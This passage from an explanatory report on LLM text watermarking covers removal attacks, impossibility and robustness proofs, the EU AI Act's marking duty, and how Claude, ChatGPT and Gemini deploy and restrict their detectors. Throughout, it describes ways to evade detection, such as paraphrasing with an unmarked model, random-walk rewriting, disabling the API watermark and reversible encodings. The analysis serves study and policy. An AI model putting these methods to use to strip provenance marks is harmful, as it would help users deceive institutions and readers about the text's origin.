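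The estimates don't measure whether the text was still usable. Replacing words with synonyms raised the number of grammatical errors per SynthID-Text passage from about 2 to 24, so few users would want the result. Paraphrasing with Pegasus left almost no errors but lost more of the meaning than translation did. A third scheme, which hides a cryptographic signature in the text, failed under all nine attacks.

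A threshold can also be too favourable to the attacker. Huang and colleagues counted text as watermarked only if its SynthID-Text score was above 0.52, whatever its length. For 1,500 tokens of unmarked text, a score of 0.52 would be about eight standard deviations above the average if the individual values were independent. A provider could use a much lower threshold for texts this long and catch some of the 88.3% that passed as unmarked.

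An attack's success rate can depend even more on whether it has to preserve the text's meaning. An earlier attack called SIRA masks the surprising words and has a model fill the gaps. Hwang and colleagues measured evasion and meaning separately, and found that SIRA evaded detection for 57.6% to 99.8% of texts. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it removed the mark and kept the meaning similar. On 1,500-token Unigram texts, they found that SIRA removed the mark 88% of the time but had a success rate of 0.5%, because it rarely kept the meaning similar enough.

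Common tests would make such numbers easier to compare. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues) presents a platform that runs many attacks against ten schemes. For *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) tuned eight schemes on the same data, then compared them on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. They found that no scheme performed consistently across the levels, and that common ways of handling text can weaken a watermark substantially even when no one is trying to hide anything. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that someone tried to remove it.

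### Users with and without another model

Most of these attacks need a second model without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with such a model could write the text with it from the start, unless every major provider adds watermarks.

Removing a watermark is worthwhile mainly when the marked model is better at the task than the user's own, an assumption Diaa and colleagues state explicitly. Their paraphrasers were up to 46 times smaller than the provider's model and still preserved the text's judged quality, so a user can take the ideas from a strong model and the wording from a weak one. This evidence covers essays, stories, reports and news-like text. Diaa and colleagues didn't test source code, and automatic scores for similar meaning may miss a small error that ruins a proof or a set of medical instructions. For such work, checking the rewrite could take longer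 than removing the watermark.

A watermark is harder to remove for a user who has only the marked model. If they ask it to paraphrase or translate its own answer, the sampling code marks the new version too. They can use simple software to swap words, which damages the grammar, or to translate the text into another language and back, which often leaves the mark detectable. Otherwise they have to rewrite the text by hand.

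The graduate students' rewrites became detectable at about 800 tokens, roughly 600 English words, with a very strict threshold. By the same arithmetic, they would be detectable at about 240 tokens with a false-positive rate of 1%. Rewording by hand may therefore be enough to avoid detection in a short answer or an email. For a full essay, the user would have to do a good part of the writing themselves, because they would need to avoid the original's phrasing more thoroughly than the students, who were competing for a prize.

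## What can be proved about robust watermarks

Experiments can show that existing watermarks fail against existing paraphrasers, but ruling out a better watermark requires a proof whose assumptions hold for real text and real users.

### Why no watermark survives every attacker

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text clearly worse. Their attacker doesn't have the key or know which scheme the provider uses. The attacker only needs text of similar quality, not a paraphrase, so a student with a watermarked essay could use any unwatermarked essay that would get the same grade.

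The proof has three premises:

1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still at least as good an answer to the prompt.
2. The attacker can make small random changes, and a reasonable share of them keep the quality.
3. Chains of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker repeatedly changes a few words, keeping each change only if the new version is as good as the original. This is a random walk through the good answers, and after enough steps the current text no longer depends on where the walk began, much as the order of a well-shuffled deck no longer depends on its starting order. Neither the changes nor the judgements depend on the key, so the final text is unrelated to it, and the detector flags that text no more often than its false-positive rate.

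Suppose a 200-word text with a fixed green list has 160 green words, which gives a z-score of 8.5. Each accepted step replaces one random word, and the new word has an even chance of being green, so on average the step removes 1/200 of the remaining surplus of green words. After 150 accepted steps z is about 4, and after 1,000 it is close to zero. If only half of the proposed changes preserve the text's quality, the attacker needs twice as many attempts.

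In the simpler version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − f)/2, where f is the false-positive rate. If f is 10%, that is 45%. The probability is halved because this version assumes the third premise only for starting texts of at least median quality. If the premise also holds for weaker starting texts, the probability approaches 1 − f, or 90% in this example.

### Whether the premises hold for text

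The first premise is plausible for essays and stories, since checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could ask the watermarked model to grade the text. The premise is less plausible for a legal opinion, where a student and a weak model might both miss a false claim. The walk doesn't preserve meaning, so an essay may end up making different points. A user who needs particular content has to reject changes that lose it, which leaves fewer acceptable texts.

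An attacker can easily make small changes by blanking out a few words and having a small unwatermarked model fill them in. Some prompts, such as a set of equations whose solution must follow an exact format, have only one good answer. Any change to that answer lowers its quality, but the provider has no room to add a watermark either.

The third premise, that small changes connect the good answers, is the hardest to check. Two good essays may have such different structures that every word-by-word path between them passes through nonsense. Zhang and colleagues argue that watermarking requires many good answers, but that doesn't show that the answers are connected. The theorem also gives no figure for how many steps a walk through real text would take. In practice, however, an attacker doesn't need the premise to hold fully, because the text's score only has to fall below the detector's threshold.

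Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news texts from Llama-2-7B. A small language model generated changes, and a scoring model, together with GPT-3.5 or a grammar corrector, filtered them. GPT-4 then rated the results against the originals from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the changed text).

| Scheme | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's preference |
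|---|---|---|---|
| Green list with a seed window | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Distortion-free scheme with a secret list | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The small model couldn't have written texts this good alone. GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version in all 40 comparisons with texts the small model wrote by itself, so the quality check was essential. The walks didn't remove the watermark completely. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate has a threshold of 1.645, so it would still flag close to half of the green-list texts if their scores are spread evenly around 1.6. Zhang and colleagues stopped the walks once the average score fell below that threshold, and they expect longer walks to remove more of the watermark.

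They also describe, as a thought experiment, a version that uses only the prompt. Suppose a request has a million good answers, and the user adds an arbitrary numerical condition that one text in a million meets. On average, only one good answer meets it, so the model can't hide a mark in its choice of answer. Models in 2023 couldn't calculate even simple conditions of this kind. A model that can might still have to go through about a million candidates to find one that meets the condition.

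### A limit on detectors

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a different kind of limit, which applies to every detector and does not involve an attacker. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text is in the set and the probability that a machine text is. If people write "overcast" rather than "gray" 50% of the time and a model does so 70% of the time, the TV for that choice is 0.2.

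Any detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches at most 21% of machine text. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, with the detection rate capped at 1, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, called AUC in the paraphrasing experiments, here measures how well a detector separates machine text from human text. Random guessing gives 0.5. With a TV of 0.2, the best possible detector reaches 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

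*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that this limit loosens quickly with more text. As long as the two sources differ at all, the TV between collections of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. For independent choices between "overcast" and "gray", the numbers are:

| Choices observed | TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
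| 10 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Sentences in an essay aren't independent, but the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports a similar result for dependent samples.

The limit mainly affects detectors that look for machine-like writing. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the total variation distance between human and machine text shrinks as models improve, but they note that a watermark can make it large, which puts the limit close to 1. Rewriting can reduce the distance again. If an unmarked model replaces all the wording, the only difference left is between that model's style and human writing. More samples then help only to the extent that each still carries some trace.

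### Guarantees against a limited number of changes

Unigram's designers, Zhao and colleagues, proved that its z-score can fall only by a limited amount for each insertion, deletion or replacement of a token. The guarantee holds whichever edits the attacker chooses, even with outside information and unlimited computing power. In the 200-word example, the most damaging edit turns a green word red, which lowers z by 0.14. No set of 31 edits can therefore bring z from 8.5 to below 4. (The theorem as printed would allow 50 edits. But turning 50 green words red would lower z to 1.4, so the printed formula appears to omit a factor of 1/√(g(1 − g)), which is 2 when half of the vocabulary is green.)

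The number of edits the watermark can withstand grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is a poor measure of paraphrasing, which can change most of the words while keeping the meaning.

Another guarantee concerns open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their users run the sampling code themselves, so they can delete a watermark from it. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the watermark in the parameters. The last layer of a model can add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score, and the method shifts each bias by a small random amount. The detector uses these shifts as its key and adds up the shifts of all the distinct tokens in a text. The sum should be about zero for unmarked text and clearly positive for marked text.

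The proof assumes that the attacker has only the marked model, because someone who also had the original could subtract it from the marked one and see the shifts. It also assumes that, from the attacker's point of view, the original biases are equally likely to lie in any direction from the marked ones. The attacker then doesn't know which way to move the biases and has to move them so far that the change ruins the model's writing. With n tokens in the vocabulary, the distance needed to remove the mark is on the order of √n/√(log n) times the distance the mark added, or about 57 times for 50,000 tokens, ignoring constants.

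Christ and colleagues tested this on two models from the OPT family, with replies of about 300 tokens. The strongest attack they tried had to reduce the quality score to 0 out of 100 before detection fell to 50%. For detection from text, the proof covers only attackers who change the last layer's biases. They leave attackers who retrain the whole model to future work. The proof also can't cover someone with enough data to train a good model of their own.

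### Many prompts and one final text

A user who refines prompts and combines passages from several replies falls outside most guarantees. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach point out that earlier proofs covered one reply to one prompt, fixed in advance. They define robustness to adaptive prompting through a game:

1. The provider picks a random key.
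2. The user sends prompts, choosing each in the light of earlier replies, and then produces a final text by any method.
3. A fixed rule, the robustness condition, checks whether the final text retains enough of the replies.
4. The user wins if the text meets the condition but the detector misses the mark.

A scheme is adaptively robust if every user with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

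Robustness for one prompt doesn't guarantee robustness when users can build prompts from earlier replies. Suppose the sampling code switches off the watermark whenever the prompt already contains marked text. A prompt written without knowledge of the key almost never contains marked text, so the scheme meets the older definition. But a user can paste a marked reply into the next prompt and receive an unmarked answer. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn suggested this example after finding an error in an earlier version of the paper.

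The robustness condition depends on blocks, which are passages with enough entropy given the prompt and the preceding text. The entropy requirement is unavoidable. If a user asks for the Gettysburg Address, the detector can't flag a correct reply without also flagging Lincoln's own text. For each scheme, a provider has to specify what counts as a block, how closely the final text must match it, and how many blocks must survive.

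Cohen and colleagues proved adaptive robustness for a watermark that Christ, Gunn and Zamir proposed in 2023. That watermark is undetectable, so nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, however many prompts they send. Tests that compare a model's choices after different filler phrases would fail against it, because it takes its seeds from stretches of the reply so unpredictable that they almost never recur.

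The proof of adaptive robustness uses the same property. Because seeds almost never repeat, the replies behave as if each had its own independent random numbers. If a user defeats the detector after q prompts, the surviving block came from one of the q replies, so the overall chance of failure is at most about q times the chance for a single reply. If the chance for a single reply were one in 2⁴⁰, a user who sent a million prompts would have less than a one in a million chance of success.

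This scheme's guarantee requires the final text to contain at least one block copied exactly from one of the replies. The user may put anything before and after the block, because the detector checks every passage separately. But the block must be long. The proof treats text as binary digits, and a block of ℓ digits needs about 11.5 λ√ℓ bits of entropy, where λ is a security parameter that controls the chance of failure. With λ = 20 and a generous half a bit of entropy per digit, the block needs about 213,000 digits, or nearly 12,000 tokens at 18 digits per token. A detector may work on much shorter text, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

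The guarantee also doesn't cover reversible encodings, because it requires an exact copy. If a model writes a star after every word and the user deletes the stars, no two neighbouring words in the final text form an exact copy of anything in the reply. The text no longer meets the robustness condition, so a missed watermark doesn't count as a failure. The same applies to a substitution code that the user decodes afterwards, and to a full rewrite by another model. The theorem does rule out a prompt that makes the model produce high-entropy text which the user can copy word for word without the mark.

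Cohen and colleagues also show how to trace text to an account. A 28-bit number can distinguish 268 million accounts. For each of the 28 positions, the provider holds one key for 0 and one for 1, and the sampling code marks each block with the key for a randomly chosen position. The detector tries all 56 keys and reads off the account number. Because the positions are random, it takes about 110 blocks on average to cover them all, though one block is enough to detect that the text is marked. If several users mix their replies, a special code can identify at least one of them without accusing anyone else, but it needs many more blocks. Because the blocks must be so long, the method works in principle but is far from usable on ordinary chat replies.

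Later schemes tolerate changes within a block. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), Christ and Gunn replace the model's random numbers with codewords that look random to anyone without the key. The reply is a noisy copy of a codeword, and the detector can correct a certain share of errors, including some that the user adds. But *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) notes that the guarantee for earlier codes of this kind holds only if the errors don't depend on the key, and credits Cohen and colleagues with pointing this out. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) has the stricter goal of withstanding a small number of edits even by someone who knows the key.

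### Why the theorems are compatible

Zhang and colleagues' theorem and Unigram's guarantee both hold in the 200-word example. The text stays above the threshold after any 31 edits, and the random walk reaches the threshold after 150 steps, when it has replaced about 106 different words. The two results are compatible because Unigram's guarantee covers a limited number of edits, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker may make any number as long as the text stays good. A long enough walk also leaves none of the intact blocks that Cohen and colleagues' condition requires.

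Every robustness guarantee needs some such limit. As Zhao and colleagues explain in the survey *SoK*, someone can discard the marked text and hand in something unrelated, and a detector that flagged that text would also flag innocent writers. Zhang and colleagues call watermarks that resist only specified changes "weak", but suggest using them to keep machine-written text out of training data or to make cheating less convenient.

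### Testing against a stated list of changes

If a watermark can resist only some changes, a provider can state which ones and publish the error rates. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) proposes a way to do this under the EU's AI Act. In a voluntary code of practice finalised in June 2026, the European Commission asks providers to mark free-form texts longer than 200 tokens and to test their marks against synonym swaps, inserted and deleted characters, paraphrasing, repeated translation and deliberate attacks.

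The proposed certificate would list the languages, text lengths and kinds of editing for which the provider has tested its detector. For each combination, the provider collects texts known to be marked and others known to be unmarked. The detector compares a disputed text with both groups and returns one of three results: watermark supported, not supported, or inconclusive.

Suppose there are 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts, and 2 of the unmarked ones score as high as the disputed text. Counting the disputed text, that is 3 in 501, or 0.6%, which is below a 1% limit for false attribution, so the detector rules out "unmarked". If 60 of the marked texts score as low as the disputed text, the share is 61 in 501, or 12%. This is above a 10% limit for wrongly ruling out a mark, so "marked" remains possible and the verdict is "supported". If 20 unmarked texts had scored as high as the disputed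 text, both explanations would remain possible and the verdict would be inconclusive.

Delbianco and colleagues simulated a one-round version of SynthID-Text's tournament with a four-token seed window. With 10% of tokens replaced at random, the detector classed only 23.9% of watermarked texts as "supported" at 200 tokens, and about two-thirds as inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it classed 89.9% as supported. The code of practice therefore calls for a watermark at a length well below that at which this detector could reliably find one after light editing.

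The simulation also showed an easy mistake to make when certifying a watermark. A provider might calculate its robustness as if the text contained only the positions whose evidence survives editing. But the detector can't tell which positions those are, so the damaged ones add noise. For texts with 4,000 scored tokens, this mistake would lead the provider to certify that the watermark tolerates replacement of 36% of tokens, when the true limit is 20%.

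Tokens in the simulation were independent, unlike those in real text, and the formula for lost evidence covers only random replacements, so a provider would have to measure the effects of paraphrasing and translation directly. The error limits also apply only when a disputed text resembles the texts used for comparison. When Delbianco and colleagues replaced 15% of the tokens in marked texts but compared them with unedited ones, the detector wrongly ruled out the mark in 80% to 99.8% of cases, against a nominal 10%. Users also break this assumption if they choose prompts and edits to defeat the detector or keep submitting new drafts until the verdict changes.

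## Text watermarks in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Until 2026, Google's Gemini was the only one of the three with a text watermark. Anthropic and OpenAI added theirs because European law began to require it. The law leaves much of the design to providers, and their choices affect how easily a user can get unmarked text.

### The European duty

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Commission, the technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible. Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider therefore doesn't necessarily break the law if a determined user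 can remove its watermark.

According to Delbianco and colleagues, the duty doesn't apply when a system helps with standard editing and doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. They also report that an amendment in July 2026 set a compliance deadline of December 2, 2026 for systems on the market before August 2. The Commission published guidelines in July on how the duty applies to special cases, such as source code and output meant only for other machines.

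Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice that accompanies the law. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply with the law, while other providers must convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

For most content, the Code requires both signed metadata (information stored in the file) and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark, because metadata is lost when someone copies the text. According to the law firm Freshfields, text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. China relies more on metadata. Its rules require providers to put a hidden label in the file. The label survives any rewording but is lost when someone copies the text out of the file.

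Signatories must test how well their watermarks survive ordinary edits and deliberate attacks, and document the results. Delbianco and colleagues note that the law sets no single statistical threshold for compliance, so a provider can meet its testing commitment even if it reports that paraphrasing usually removes the watermark.

The Code also lets providers restrict access to text detectors when unreliable results could mislead people. Verified experts with a legitimate need must still have useful access, and the restriction may last only until more reliable methods exist. Providers must make their detection systems interoperable by February 2, 2027. Users of a detector must be able to download a signed result. According to the law firm PLMJ, the result includes a timestamp and a hash of the text. If someone changes the text afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

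### What a user can change

The three companies give users different amounts of control:

| | Claude | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain | SynthID-Text |
| Consumer products | On worldwide | On by default in the EU only | On for most generated text |
| Programming interface (API) | On | Off unless the customer turns it on | Unclear |
| Ways to get unmarked text from the service | Some older models at non-default settings may fail to mark reliably | Use the API with the watermark off, or ChatGPT outside the EU | Unclear |

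Anthropic watermarks text from supported Claude models in its apps, its API and its programming tool, Claude Code, and describes no way to opt out. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services get the watermark too. Anthropic says it marks text outside Europe because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

Anthropic warns that six older Claude models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not watermark text reliably at non-default sampling settings. It gives no such warning for later models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

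OpenAI announced its watermark on October 5, 2026. It planned to add the watermark over the following weeks to eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, for EU users on all plans (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Elsewhere, these products don't add it by default. API customers anywhere can turn it on for selected models, and OpenAI leaves them to decide how it fits their legal obligations.

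API customers can therefore avoid the watermark by leaving it off, even in Europe. They could also paraphrase marked text using a model with the watermark off, which might be as capable as the model that wrote the original. People who use another company's product built on OpenAI's API can't make this choice, because the operator decides for them, and they may not know what it chose.

Google's current use of text watermarks is harder to establish. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in August 2026 that Google uses SynthID to watermark most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It is unclear from "most" which models and products are exceptions. In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign of the watermark in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, but the API may have changed since.

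More providers are adopting watermarks. On December 2, 2026, the day the transition period ended, the French company Mistral published its own method. Its paper, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The method uses several secret keys to keep replies varied, as Meta's first version of TextSeal did.

### Who may use the detectors

Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't check whether a text carries Claude's watermark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can request access. So can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law.

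OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. Google has also agreed to the Code, according to Information Age, so it can restrict its text detector but must give verified experts useful access.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and audio for OpenAI's marks. Anthropic has a free public checker for the signed metadata that Claude attaches to files. But OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain report, also told Fan that unrestricted access would help attackers remove the watermark.

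A restricted detector also puts an accused person at a disadvantage. For example, a university may qualify for access while a student doesn't. The student can use the signed result to confirm which text the university tested, but can't repeat the test or try it on their other essays.

Because each company has its own key, a negative result from Claude's detector doesn't rule out ChatGPT or Gemini. Checking for all of them takes several tests, and each one can give a false positive. With five independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 4.9% of unmarked texts would trigger at least one. Interoperable detection should make the checks more convenient, but it won't lower this overall rate unless the combined system uses stricter thresholds.

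### How well OpenAI's watermark performs

OpenAI set its detector to a target false-positive rate of 1%. On psychology text, it detected about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words) and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics, where writers have less choice of words.

The psychology figures suggest that some passages carry much less of the watermark than others. If every passage carried the same evidence per token and the scores followed bell curves, doubling the length would raise detection from 80% to about 98% rather than 95%.

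Editing has a larger effect. Fan gives OpenAI's results for 400-token passages in which the company replaced some words with synonyms. The table's last two columns are predictions from the formula for random edits, which depends on the seed window's length. They assume that each replaced word is one token and the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Words replaced | Detection, OpenAI's test | Predicted, two-token window | Predicted, three-token window |
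|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% | 65% | 55% |
| 25% | 17% | 23% | 13% |

The measured drop is close to what the formula predicts for a short seed window, so it can be explained without assuming a special weakness in textGrain. A person could replace 10% of a 300-word answer, about 30 words, by hand in a few minutes. After 25% of the words change, the detector would need about 3,000 tokens to reach 92% again.

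These tests replaced words with synonyms, and a paraphrase by another model can change far more of the text. They also came from the company that makes the watermark. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison in the company's documents. In Meta's tests on unedited 200-token answers, the difference between textGrain and SynthID-Text was within the margin of error.

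Anthropic gives no detection rates for Claude in its announcement or on its help page. It expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. SynthID-Text normally uses a four-token seed window, so the formula predicts that scattered edits would weaken it somewhat faster than they weakened textGrain. Anthropic's settings could differ, so that prediction may not hold for its version.

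### Whether the watermark makes answers worse

Google has run the largest test of whether watermarking affects text quality. It applied SynthID-Text to part of Gemini's live traffic and compared how often users gave watermarked and unwatermarked replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

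Anthropic reports that its internal tests showed no effect of watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers. According to Fan, OpenAI tested its Astra model on several benchmarks with the watermark on and found no practically meaningful loss in performance.

These results are good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, but weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because readers may not notice a wrong date in a fluent summary. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested accuracy directly. They gave models documents containing the answer to a question, then compared the replies with and without a watermark under the same settings.

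Ye and colleagues measure the net loss of accuracy by counting the answers that change from right to wrong and subtracting those that change from wrong to right. If 50 of 1,000 answers got worse and 10 got better, the loss would be 4 percentage points. They found a loss with all six watermarking methods they tested, including the green list, Aaronson's method and a version of SynthID. The loss was generally larger when the watermark was easier to detect. With the green list, accuracy fell most for numbers and dates.

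The paper proposes two ways a watermark could cause these errors. The watermark can directly favour a wrong word over the right one, or it can change an earlier, harmless word and so alter how the model continues. In the paper's example, the documents give the date of a meeting as May 12. The watermark leads the model to write "session" instead of "meeting", and the model then relies less on the documents and writes "May 21".

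To test the second cause, the researchers turned off the watermark only when the next word was a fact. The models' attention heads still gave less weight to the relevant part of the documents as the watermark in the preceding text got stronger. This weight also fell when the same question came later in a series, but much less without a watermark.

The result is surprising for distortion-free schemes. If a scheme leaves the probability of each complete reply unchanged on average over keys, it should on average correct as many answers as it spoils. Ye and colleagues reply that such a scheme can still cause errors in individual answers. That explains why some answers get worse, but not why more get worse than better. Repeated seed windows, the choice of a particular key, or differences between the tested implementations and the theoretical schemes could produce a real imbalance.

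Ye and colleagues needed access to the models' internal attention, which users of Claude and Gemini don't have, so their results don't measure how many errors the deployed watermarks cause. But they do identify a test that thumbs-up ratings can't replace. Providers could ask their models questions about supplied documents, with the watermark on and off, and publish the difference in accuracy.

The problem may also be fixable. Ye and colleagues turned off the watermark for tokens that matched names, dates and numbers in the documents, and increased the model's attention to the relevant passages. With both changes, the watermark caused about 90% fewer factual errors at the same 90% detection rate. A provider would lose little evidence by leaving such words unmarked, since an accurate answer rarely allows more than one date.

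### Whether a removable watermark is worth having

OpenAI had a text watermark well before it launched one. In 2024 it wrote that bad actors could trivially circumvent the watermark, for example by having another model reword the text or by using a version of the emoji attack. The law had changed by 2026, but the company's results for synonyms that year don't contradict its earlier judgement.

*Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that text leaves little room for a watermark because almost any change to a sentence is visible. An image, by contrast, contains a lot of noise that people can't see, so a provider can hide a pattern there. Later experiments on paraphrasing support Goedecke's conclusion for users who have a second model.

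Even so, Goedecke gives a reason for a provider to use watermarks rather than check how well a text matches its model's predictions. He expects that check to flag too many people whose style happens to resemble the model's. A person is far less likely to reproduce a secret watermark by accident. Delbianco and colleagues similarly note that detectors of machine-like style have wrongly flagged non-native English writers at especially high rates. A watermark detector avoids some of this bias, though its errors can still vary with language and topic.

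Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries that if people get used to seeing marks on machine-made content, they may trust content that passes as genuine. The objection is serious for text because the people with the strongest reasons to deceive are also the most likely to remove the watermark or use a model without one.

Defenders make a more modest case. Li expects textGrain to help mainly with text that people copy and publish unchanged, and to do little against careful rewriting. In *On AI Text Watermarking*, Erz (2026) thinks that many critics misunderstand either the effect of watermarks or the purpose of the law. The Commission says that purpose is to reduce deception and manipulation and to protect the information ecosystem.

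For that purpose, the watermark seems useful when the detector doesn't need to catch every text, such as in spotting accounts that post unedited machine-written text in bulk. It is a poor defence against an organised disinformation campaign, which can afford a second model.

Some users worry instead that the watermark will expose everyone who uses AI. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, rejects the idea that it works like a "scarlet letter". The watermark contains no information about the user, and few people can currently test for it. That is reassuring for someone who posts a comment online, but less so for an employee or student whose institution bans AI and has access to the detector.

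### What a result proves about a person

A detector tests whether the words in a text fit a company's watermark key, but a school or employer usually wants to know something else, such as whether a person did their own work. The table shows how much the answers to these two questions can differ for a text of about 300 words.

| What the person did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Copied a marked answer without changing it | Watermark found |
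| Wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it into English | Watermark found |
| Wrote an essay and had Claude correct the grammar | No watermark found |
| Had ChatGPT write an essay with the watermark on, then replaced a quarter of the words | No watermark found |
| Had a model without a watermark write the essay | No watermark found |

Translation leaves a watermark because the model chooses every word, even though the ideas and argument are the person's. Proofreading usually doesn't leave one, and in the earlier example of a 500-word essay with 20 corrections, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag the essay only about 3% of the time.

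A model asked to "improve" an essay may make a few corrections or write a completely new text, and the watermark gets stronger as the model replaces more words. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

The strength of the result doesn't show how much of the text the model wrote either. Under the same assumptions as the predictions for textGrain, a 400-token text gets about the same score whether a person wrote half of it and copied the rest from the model, or the model wrote all of it and the person replaced about a fifth of the words. OpenAI therefore warns that its watermark can't measure how much of a text a person wrote. It also can't establish who owns the text, who is legally responsible for it or whether it is true.

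The reliability of a result also depends on how common marked texts are. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and 100 of them came from a model with textGrain. The next table uses OpenAI's detection rates and assumes that exactly 1% of the unmarked essays trigger a false alarm.

| | Students copied the text unchanged | Students replaced 25% of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Marked essays flagged | 92 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
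| Unmarked essays flagged | 9 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Share of flagged essays that came from the model | 91% | 65% |
| Share of unflagged essays that came from the model | 0.9% | 8.5% |

If the students copied carelessly, the absence of a flag is fairly strong evidence that an essay didn't come from that model. If they edited, it is almost no evidence, because 8.5% of the unflagged essays came from the model, compared with 10% of all essays. The university doesn't know which column applies. Even in the first column, 9 of the 101 flagged students did nothing that would leave a watermark, and some of the other 92 may have used the model only to translate.

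Detecting a watermark in a published text doesn't prove that the publisher broke the law. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that meets both conditions can therefore publish an unlabelled article that carries Claude's watermark and still comply with the law.

Under the Code, providers must explain the limits of a detection result and not present it as conclusive when the evidence doesn't justify that. Fan recommends that schools and media organisations treat a positive result only as a reason for a person to look more closely. If a student had an essay translated, the original Spanish text would be better evidence of who wrote it than running the detector again. Whether the translation broke the rules depends on what the school allowed, so a school that plans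 to use a detector needs to tell students beforehand which uses of AI it accepts.
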